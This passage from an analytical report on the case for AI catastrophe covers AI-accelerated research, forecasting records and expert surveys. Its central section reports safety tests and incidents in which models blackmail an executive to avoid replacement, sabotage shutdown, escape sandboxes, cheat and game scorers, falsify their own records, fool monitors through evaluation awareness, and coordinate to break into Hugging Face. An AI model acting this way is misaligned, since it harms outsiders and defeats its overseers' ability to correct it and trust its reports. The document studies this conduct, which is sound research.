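If experimental compute stays on its old trend, making software improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour multiple has to keep growing to maintain the new speed. Cotra roughly estimates that the multiple is ten today. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve, up from about four with an earlier model, Claude Mythos.

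The agreement between ten and twelve is weaker evidence than it seems, because Cotra describes the ten as very uncertain and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had actually made them 19% slower. The models have improved greatly since then, but people presumably haven't become better at judging their own speed.

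Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects to the assumption that experimental compute stays on its old path. A company has a strong incentive to fund more experiments when its researchers suddenly get more done. Allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's estimate of 80% to less than half. Anthropic's progress would be just as fast on this account, but a regulator could slow it by limiting the computing power companies use for research.

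The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposes a more radical alternative in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length, and nobody attributed that to AI doing the research. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed in late 2025, perhaps because it got the same benefit a year later. If so, each company has had a single jump, and there is no feedback loop to extrapolate. The public evidence doesn't rule this out, though the redacted evidence may.

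An experiment would be better evidence than self-reports or inference from a trend. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Opus 4.6 came out in early 2026, so this is a large gain for less than a year. But the pilot covered one task, of a kind that suits AI well, and had no group working without AI.

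This evidence makes it likely that AI is speeding up AI research substantially, at least at one company, but it doesn't yet show that the gains compound. If they do, progress should accelerate again at Anthropic during 2027, and other laboratories should follow. If nostalgebraist is right, progress should continue at about its present rate. Even then, there would be good reasons to worry about speed, because AI is already advancing quickly compared with how fast legislatures act.

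### The record of forecasts

Forecasters have moved their predictions earlier in response to these results. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November 2026. In it, every author says that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow progress by a lot. Previously, the author with the earliest forecast had given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. Their estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. Another forecasting group, Sentinel, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026).

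These forecasts shouldn't count as evidence separate from the measurements. The AI Futures Project changed its dates mainly because it estimates that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research. If that speed-up turns out to be a one-time jump, much of the case for the new dates disappears.

The weight forecasts deserve also depends on the forecasters' track records. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. The leaders of AI companies, who have the most to gain from hype, were the most accurate group, though slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but according to Todd they had reached $100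 billion by July. Todd himself, who was more bullish than most, predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of the year, but they reached 94% by September.

Forecasters' errors have nearly all gone in one direction, which suggests that they should raise their estimates but doesn't show by how much. The record isn't quite as one-sided as Todd's title suggests, though. In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025) concluded in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress that year had been slower than the fast path he had earlier thought plausible, on which models would already have reached an eight-hour horizon. A year later he guessed too low. He expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz, well below METR's central estimate for Anthropic.

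Forecasters may sometimes call a prediction wrong when it isn't. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March, after one new model had reached about 12 hours, Cotra (2026) called forecasts like this much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR's figure had risen to 27 hours by November. The tasks had changed since the prediction, so nobody can score it exactly, but it looks good.

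Forecasts of benchmark results can be checked within a year or two, so people can learn from them. Forecasts of superintelligence have almost no track record, apart from predicted dates that have passed without it. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that someone would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. A forecaster who underestimated progress on every benchmark since 2024 could still be right that superintelligence is far away, if benchmarks don't measure the remaining obstacles.

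On the speed premise, the forecasting record mainly undermines confident claims that there is plenty of time. Superforecasters' long timelines deserve less deference than in 2024, and a sensible legislator would neither rule out 2028 nor plan for it alone.

### Slow diffusion

AI's measured effect on the economy still looks modest. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. The investment is enormous, but most of the money goes on imports. Both figures reflect spending on AI and its effect on share prices, and provide little evidence of whether AI makes workers more productive. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

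Narayanan and Kapoor argue for treating AI as normal technology partly because adoption lags behind capability. Factories took decades to benefit much from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around them. Similarly, a hospital that buys an AI system has to connect it to its records, work out who is liable for mistakes and retrain its staff. The release of a better model does not speed up this work. If most of the economy adopts AI this slowly, people will have years to notice problems before AI runs power grids or banks.

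AI capabilities can grow quickly while the economy grows slowly. Suppose AI cuts the cost of programming by two-thirds, and programming accounts for 2% of what the economy spends. Total costs fall by only 1.3%, even though programmers' work has changed radically. The tasks that AI does badly soon account for most of the remaining cost. Unreliability also slows adoption, because a firm that has to check every answer saves little time. Even the best model scores only 41.3% on freelance projects, so its work needs a lot of checking.

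Slow diffusion of AI makes some routes to takeover less likely. A misaligned system would have more trouble controlling an economy that still depends on people, and a gradual loss of control would probably take longer. Slow diffusion is also a good argument for rules on the use of AI, since regulators would have time to write them.

It is a much weaker objection to the speed premise, because an intelligence explosion requires only one industry to adopt AI quickly. AI laboratories are the obvious candidates, since they work on computers, face few regulators, and have the staff who know the models best. Productivity statistics could show little change while a laboratory automated its own research. For the same reason, Naam's data from inside OpenAI challenge the speed premise more seriously than the GDP figures do. If models kept setting records while their developers could still trust them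 only with 12-minute jobs, the records would be a poor guide to future progress.

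## Safety tests and incidents with current AI systems

Researchers cannot check whether a superintelligence would have the wrong goals or try to gain power, but they can look for smaller versions of both failures in existing systems. Some of the evidence comes from tests, in which researchers build a situation that might provoke misbehaviour and count how often it does. The rest comes from incidents, in which a system caused harm that nobody intended. Tests let researchers compare models and change one condition at a time, but the situations are artificial and the model may notice this. Incidents involve real victims, but they have no control group and their frequency is hard to estimate.

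### Tests built to provoke misbehaviour

The best-known test of 2025 is reported in *Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published. Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models from several companies access to a fictional firm's email. In the main version, the emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%. In a control version, where nobody threatened to replace the model and its goal fitted the firm's plans, blackmail almost disappeared.

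This resembles what the instrumental convergence thesis predicts, since staying in operation helps a system achieve most goals. But Lynch and colleagues had deliberately left the model few other options. An inbox containing one threat and one piece of leverage also closely resembles a story in which blackmail is the expected ending.

Tests from 2026 mostly use more ordinary temptations. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave five frontier models cybersecurity tasks and looked for cheating. All five cheated, including by searching the internet for solutions and attacking unrelated systems, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). CyberScoop reports that a model's tendency to cheat was unrelated to its ability, and that the researchers attribute this tendency to training methods.

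Anthropic published more detailed results in September 2026, after its models had broken into real systems. It built a simulated hacking exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets. An AI "auditor" simulated the outside world and tried to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted malicious software, deceived a person or broke into someone else's system. Another set of tasks could be finished only by getting out of the sandbox, the isolated environment in which a model works.

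| Claude model | Severely harmful act in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The models rank quite differently in the two columns. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox but did something severely harmful in a third of the hacking exercises, while Sonnet 4.6 had the worst record on sandboxes but a fairly good one on hacking. A model therefore doesn't have one level of misalignment that a single test could measure. Anthropic warns that the hacking rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce, because the auditor was pushing for bad behaviour.

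Anthropic's most informative comparison uses a simplified copy of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. None of the eight models in the table attacked the simulated company, but a variant of Opus 4.8 attacked it in 38% of runs (error bar about 26% to 52%). Anthropic had deliberately trained this variant in environments that encouraged reward hacking, or getting a high score in ways the designers did not intend. Since ordinary Opus 4.8 never attacked, the extra training very probably caused the attacks. This supports the misalignment premise, because it shows that rewarding small cheats can produce much more serious misbehaviour, and it also gives developers a specific problem to fix.

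Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested it in fully simulated hacking exercises with its cyber safeguards turned off. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model made unauthorised attacks more often than the earlier OpenAI models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

In December the security start-up Gray Swan published the cheating rates of 20 models. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами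 набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The worst model cheated almost 80 times as often as the best, so frequent cheating is evidently avoidable with present methods. But a company was willing to sell a model that cheats in most of Gray Swan's scenarios, which is roughly what Carlsmith feared when he wrote that developers might use systems of doubtful safety because they are profitable. If ordinary work resembled these scenarios, even the best model, at 0.8%, would cheat in about 80 of every 10,000 tasks.

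Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that such cheating is a sign of worse behavior when the stakes are higher. Anthropic's reward-hacking variant is some evidence for this view. However, a model might cut corners on a file-storage task and still refuse to do anything seriously harmful, as many people would.

In Anthropic's own tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, the model used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low, but the model said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was in a test.

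### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. When AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. AISI published this finding with its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Evaluation awareness makes good test results less reassuring because a model could behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. Suppose a model behaves perfectly in the 96% of runs where it suspects a test, but misbehaves in half of the rest. Its overall rate of misbehaviour would be only 2%, which would hide the 50% rate in situations it took to be real.

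The 96% figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaves like this, because a model can consider that it might be in a test, decide that it doesn't matter and carry on as it would have anyway. Anthropic tried to measure something closer to the worry by looking inside the model for signs that awareness of a test had affected a choice, and found them in 43% of the transcripts from its automated audit, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The pseudonymous writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

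A model's belief that it is being tested can make it look either safer or more dangerous than it is. In the blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in about 55% of the runs in which it concluded the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it concluded it was a test. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, by contrast, whenever a model did something severely harmful, it treated at least part of the situation as fake in its written reasoning, and this belief seems to have served as an excuse. Correcting for awareness therefore takes more than adding a few points to the measured rate of harmful behavior.

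Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, explain why evaluators shouldn't excuse a model for harming people it says it believes are simulated. They found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would hurt real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, although the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5. The model's stated belief that it was in a simulation may therefore have influenced its actions less than its reasoning suggests.

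XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of their training or because they recognise that they are being tested. In an experiment that supports the training explanation, Anthropic took a half-trained version of Mythos 5 and continued training a copy with more exercises in respecting boundaries. On a ten-point scale of how badly a model bends evidence to justify what it wants to do, the copy averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1. Both took the same test, so a difference in the test can't explain the gap, but the extra training might also have made the copy better at recognising tests.

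### The Hugging Face incident

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can attack software. An agent receives a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. It had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products to find out the most its models could do. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release was responsible for most of what followed.

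According to OpenAI's technical report, the problem began during training in May, when an agent that needed a missing file left a note for other agents in a software service they all shared. Others found it and added notes, and the service became an improvised message board. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the board again, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. In early July the agents' activity knocked the service offline. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the board, and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day agents had made a new board and found a new way onto the internet.

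METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, sent three researchers to OpenAI's offices to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the main board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

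Impossible tasks seem to have caused much of this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved.

The agents broke into Hugging Face largely to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal answers. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read a published paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how an agent had obtained its flag. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores, and they could have submitted the flags they already had.

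The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One gave out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own results but might help the group. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents already on the board well before the attack quickly joined in, although the agents recognised in their reasoning that it was out of scope and unethical. Some agents refused, and one hesitated over these concerns but went ahead after another posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline.

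At least a fifth of the agents showed clear interest in falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded in falsifying some entries. Wijk and colleagues found only small trials, but they could not rule out having missed better ones.

Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data and copied four private code repositories. They then turned back to OpenAI's network and gained full control of a research cluster. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity on 19 July, and the company disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

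OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". It found that much of the risk came from the test conditions. With the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT normally uses, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it had in late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though it had already improved that system using what it learned from the investigation.

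### Disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed three cases in which Claude models had got into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic disclosed a fourth in September, after searching 481 million transcripts. All four happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open.

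In the worst case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into an unrelated system and stopped when it concluded the system was real. An early version of Opus 4.6 also broke into outsiders' systems, although it tried eight times to abandon the task.

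Anthropic changed its interpretation of these cases. In July, it had described them as closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September, it said it should not have relied so heavily on a model's stated beliefs. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript while strengthening the evidence that the internet was real. The model mentioned possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model had probably stopped by luck, since it did so in only about one in eighteen reruns from the same point.

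Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The company found no goals beyond the assigned task, no attempt to hide anything and no coordination between agents.

Anthropic also described a decision it regrets. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with a few exercises that taught the model to accept failure when a legitimate obstacle made a task impossible. Anthropic released the version without these exercises because employees found it much more usable, even though it did slightly worse on alignment tests. This is useful evidence for the misalignment premise, because the company had a partial remedy and left it out for commercial reasons that seemed sensible at the time.

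In a separate case, AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). XenoSpectrum reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer, who had nothing to do with the test, to approve malicious code.

CNN and The Indian Express later reported that Meta and Google had confirmed similar intrusions by their models into real companies during tests. On 9 October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by the US government. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

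These cases don't show how often such incidents happen. There were four in 481 million transcripts, but hardly any of those transcripts combined an impossible hacking task with an open connection. When Anthropic simulated similar conditions, Mythos 5 did severe harm 82% of the time. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overstepping and deception. Such a list shows what can happen, but it would grow with more use and better detection even if models were improving.

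### Power-seeking or reckless cheating?

Security specialists tend to see the incidents as failures of containment. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar argues that the lessons are familiar ones from cybersecurity. A properly sealed test would have prevented the four incidents Anthropic found, but that doesn't explain why the models attacked strangers once they had the chance. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security alone won't prevent such incidents as agents become more capable.

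OpenAI's technical report calls the Hugging Face attack an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents at the same time. On this account, the agents were cheating on a test and went much too far, but they were not trying to gain control over people. They spent days on a plan that could not have improved their scores.

Defenders of the superintelligence argument can accept nearly all of this, because their power-seeking premise includes power sought merely as a means to another goal. OpenAI found that some agents had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and were collecting access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. This is hard to reconcile with Jerry Kaplan's view that the system just did its assigned job, and it is close to what Bostrom described. So "reckless task pursuit" may be how power-seeking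 starts, and is not really an alternative to it.

The incidents don't show Thorstad's Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the attempt to gain so much power that people permanently lose theirs. The agents were trying to get a passing grade, and as far as anyone knows, they would have sought nothing more once they had it.

One way to learn how far the behaviour goes is to test whether agents keep gathering access when it can't help with any task. The Hugging Face agents that sacrificed their own scores for the group provide limited evidence on this question, but OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication began as a side effect of training models to work in teams, and the same training might explain why the agents helped the group.

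It also matters whom an agent deceives. Wijk and colleagues found that whenever agents gave a reason for tampering with their records, they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. A sustained effort to hide from human investigators would be much stronger evidence of the scheming that Bostrom predicts. The distinction is only partly reassuring, though, because some of the altered entries were in the transcripts that the investigators had to read.

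Changing a model's instructions can also help distinguish between explanations of its behaviour. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit, reported that OpenAI's o3 model often sabotaged a script that was about to shut it down in the middle of a task. Many people took this as a sign of self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda at Google DeepMind then reran the experiment with instructions clearly stating that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the task, and the sabotage stopped. It had apparently resulted from ambiguity about which instruction mattered more. Similarly, Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5's case is more worrying because the model barely responded to moderate evidence that it was harming real systems.

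The agreed scope of the investigation at OpenAI excluded the questions most relevant to the dispute: whether the attack belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. METR has since signed an agreement with Anthropic for an independent investigation with wider access. If impossible tasks and insecure sandboxes are the whole problem, incidents should become rare as companies fix both, but if the agents' tendencies are the deeper cause, new kinds of incident should keep appearing in ordinary work, where nobody has asked a model to hack anything.

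### From correctable systems to uncorrectable ones

People could still correct every system in these cases. OpenAI shut down its research model and locked away copies of it, and Anthropic trained later models to behave better. The superintelligence argument is about a system that people could not shut down or retrain, and a system's behaviour may change once people lose that ability. Tarsney's work suggests that an agent with little chance of success has good reason to cooperate, even if it would seize power given a better chance.

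Suppose, as a made-up example, that a new model has a 60% chance of being well aligned, a 30% chance of being misaligned and careless, and a 10% chance of being misaligned and patient enough to behave until it can win. A careless model passes the safety tests one time in ten, and the other two kinds always pass. If the model passes, the chance that it is misaligned falls from 40% to about 18%, so the tests are worth doing. But the chance that it is the patient kind rises from 10% to about 14%, because the tests rule out most careless models and no patient ones.

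Bad behaviour is easier to interpret than good behaviour, because nobody can explain it away as strategic patience. It shows that training sometimes produces systems that do what their developers would have forbidden. The misalignment premise is therefore better supported than it was when the main examples were toy programs collecting keys. But the July agents wrote out their plans in plain language where investigators could read them later, which is good evidence that they were not being strategically patient. Bostrom's story allows for a stage in which systems deceive people clumsily and get caught, but it doesn't follow that the later stages will happen, since developers can also learn from the clumsy cases.

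Training that punishes visible cheating may remove the tendency to cheat, or it may teach a model to cheat less visibly. A test that measures only visible cheating would show the same improvement either way, so developers want to read the model's reasoning as well as its actions. This worked well in hindsight at OpenAI, but one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about 50%.

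Correctability is also a matter of degree. OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any point in July, but it didn't notice and start doing so until 11 days after they reached the internet. AISI reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Even a system that isn't a superintelligence can escape correction for a while if it acts faster than the people responsible for it find out.

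## Surveys of experts and the public

Advocates of a ban on superintelligence often cite expert opinion. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), claims a "broad consensus" among researchers that misaligned AI is a significant threat. It cites a survey in which 38% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, the 2023 extinction statement, and the estimates of company leaders such as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%. Such statements are good evidence only if the people who made them would have said something different had the danger been smaller.

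### The 2023 survey of AI authors

The 38% comes from a survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024). Katja Grace, the lead author, also wrote the counterarguments to the basic case for AI risk. In October 2023 the survey team wrote to researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and offered most of them $50 to take part. They received 2,778 replies from 18,459 working addresses (15%).

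Respondents had to suppose that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% probability among possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Most (68%) thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave the worst category at least a 5% chance.

Each respondent also got one of three more direct questions, chosen at random.

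| What respondents estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, if such machines exist | 5% | 9% |
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |

The last of these results is logically inconsistent, because extinction caused by losing control of AI cannot be more likely than extinction caused by AI in any way. The median answer doubled when the question named a cause, perhaps because a specific story is easier to imagine. On the three direct questions, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%.

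To its credit, the draft treaty therefore uses the lowest figure available. But it cites the 38% to support a claim about misaligned AI, and the survey question didn't mention misalignment. Researchers worried about a dictator using obedient AI could have given the same answer as those worried about misaligned AI.

The survey is more informative about the separate premises. The median respondent thought there was about an even chance that, if AI did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years. Respondents doubted that there would be a sudden leap, and gave a median probability of only 10% that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions two years after first matching them. Most (57%) thought alignment was harder than other problems in AI. Of eleven traits that some leading systems might have by 2043, taking actions to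 attain power was the only one to which the median respondent gave less than an even chance. Some respondents might answer differently now, after the Hugging Face attack.

### What later surveys add

AI Impacts, Grace's research group, repeated the survey in 2024, but its *FAQ* on methods listed the results only as "coming soon". Other surveys since 2023 have asked different questions, so it's hard to say exactly how opinion has changed.

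A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey in March 2025 with 475 respondents, mostly academics. About 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and about 70% opposed halting AGI research until there were ways to make the systems fully safe. These answers count against the possibility premise and against a ban, but they predate most of the results that now support that premise, such as the mathematical proofs of 2026.

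By November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). In Grace's 2023 survey, only 35% of respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about the future, while 38% preferred faster progress. Opinion has probably shifted, though part of the difference may come from the surveys asking different questions. "Slowing or stopping" also covers two different policies, and someone who wants a slower pace may oppose a permanent ban.

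Sceptics often cite a 2025 survey of more than 4,000 researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk when asked for their greatest worry about AI. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) takes its title from a result like this, but the result doesn't support the title, because a researcher can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. AI Impacts also points out that the survey had a response rate of 4%.

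*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a method in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. In late 2025, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had a more than 10% chance of catastrophic results within five years. These estimates are not directly comparable with Grace's 5%, because a catastrophe here could be a loss of $100 billion, less than the cost of Hurricane Katrina by Carlsmith's figures. The study contains very little about takeover, but it is more useful on the policy premise, because the experts also considered a scenario with practical safety measures, in which the number of risks above 10% fell from 18 to five. Those five included dangerous capabilities and the centralisation of power, so the experts did not think that such measures would be enough for every risk.

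Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) found that experts gave about a one in three chance that machine intelligence would turn out badly for humanity. This figure combined "bad" and "extremely bad" outcomes, so it doesn't show that experts feared extinction more at the time than in later surveys.

### Who chooses to answer

A survey with a 15% response rate could be heavily biased. If 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 6%, if none of the others agreed, to 91%, if they all did. The survey is informative about the whole group only if the people who replied resemble those who didn't.

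Self-selection can have a large effect on survey results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on the subject, using nearly the same question as Grace and colleagues. The median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among AI authors. Part of the gap may reflect two more years of AI progress, but people who attend an event about extinction are not a random sample.

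Grace's group tried to avoid this by describing the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress". Some sceptics still dropped out after seeing the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president, declined because he thought many of the questions took an existential-risk perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If hundreds of researchers did the same, the published estimates are too high.

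AI Impacts replies that few people can have decided whether to answer its survey based on how worried they were about AI. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, and only around 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. Its best argument comes from the respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median probability for extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents, so the headline figure can't be the result of answers from people who were already very worried.

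This is a convincing answer to the charge of bias, but the figure may not be very informative. Some of those respondents could not remember ever thinking about the subject, and their 5% may mean little more than "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". Researchers who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher numbers, which is mildly reassuring, though some of them may have thought about it because they were already worried.

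### Are AI researchers experts on catastrophe?

Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting. For instance, the respondents expected machines to take about 22 years to prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals, but machines took about three.

Knowing how to train a neural network also helps in judging whether present methods can go much further and whether training will produce the intended goals. It helps much less in judging whether an army could defeat a hostile AI or whether a treaty would hold. Many researchers also don't know the arguments. Intelligibberish reports that in a survey of experts by Severin Field, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

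An alternative is to ask people with a record of good forecasts. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to EA Crux Project's *Expert Opinion*, they spent four months exchanging arguments, with financial incentives to persuade one another. The gap between the groups hardly closed. By the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4%.

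The institute then had a smaller group of people worried about AI and sceptics spend weeks looking for the sources of their disagreement. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 ended at 20% and the sceptics' at 0.12%, both only slightly changed. Since the two groups shared their evidence and still differed by a factor of more than 100, they presumably disagree about something more basic, such as how far to trust a long argument about an event with no precedent.

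Averaging the two estimates does not help much, because the result depends on the method. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, but the geometric mean, which many forecasters prefer for combining very different probabilities, is about 1.5%. For a legislator relying on these two groups, the choice of method would matter more than most of the evidence.

The superforecasters underestimated AI progress on the tournament's short-term questions by more than the experts did, so it isn't safe to assume they are right because of their record. But this doesn't show that the experts are right about extinction, since a person can expect both fast progress and a good outcome.

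Estimates of small probabilities also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In one experiment, college graduates saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then gave estimates in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk from AI were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. AI Impacts replies that researchers who meant a tiny fraction of 1% would have typed 0 or 1, not 5, and that nobody seems to have replicated the effect. That reply is reasonable for people trained in mathematics, but the experiment is a good reason not to take any exact percentage from the general public seriously.

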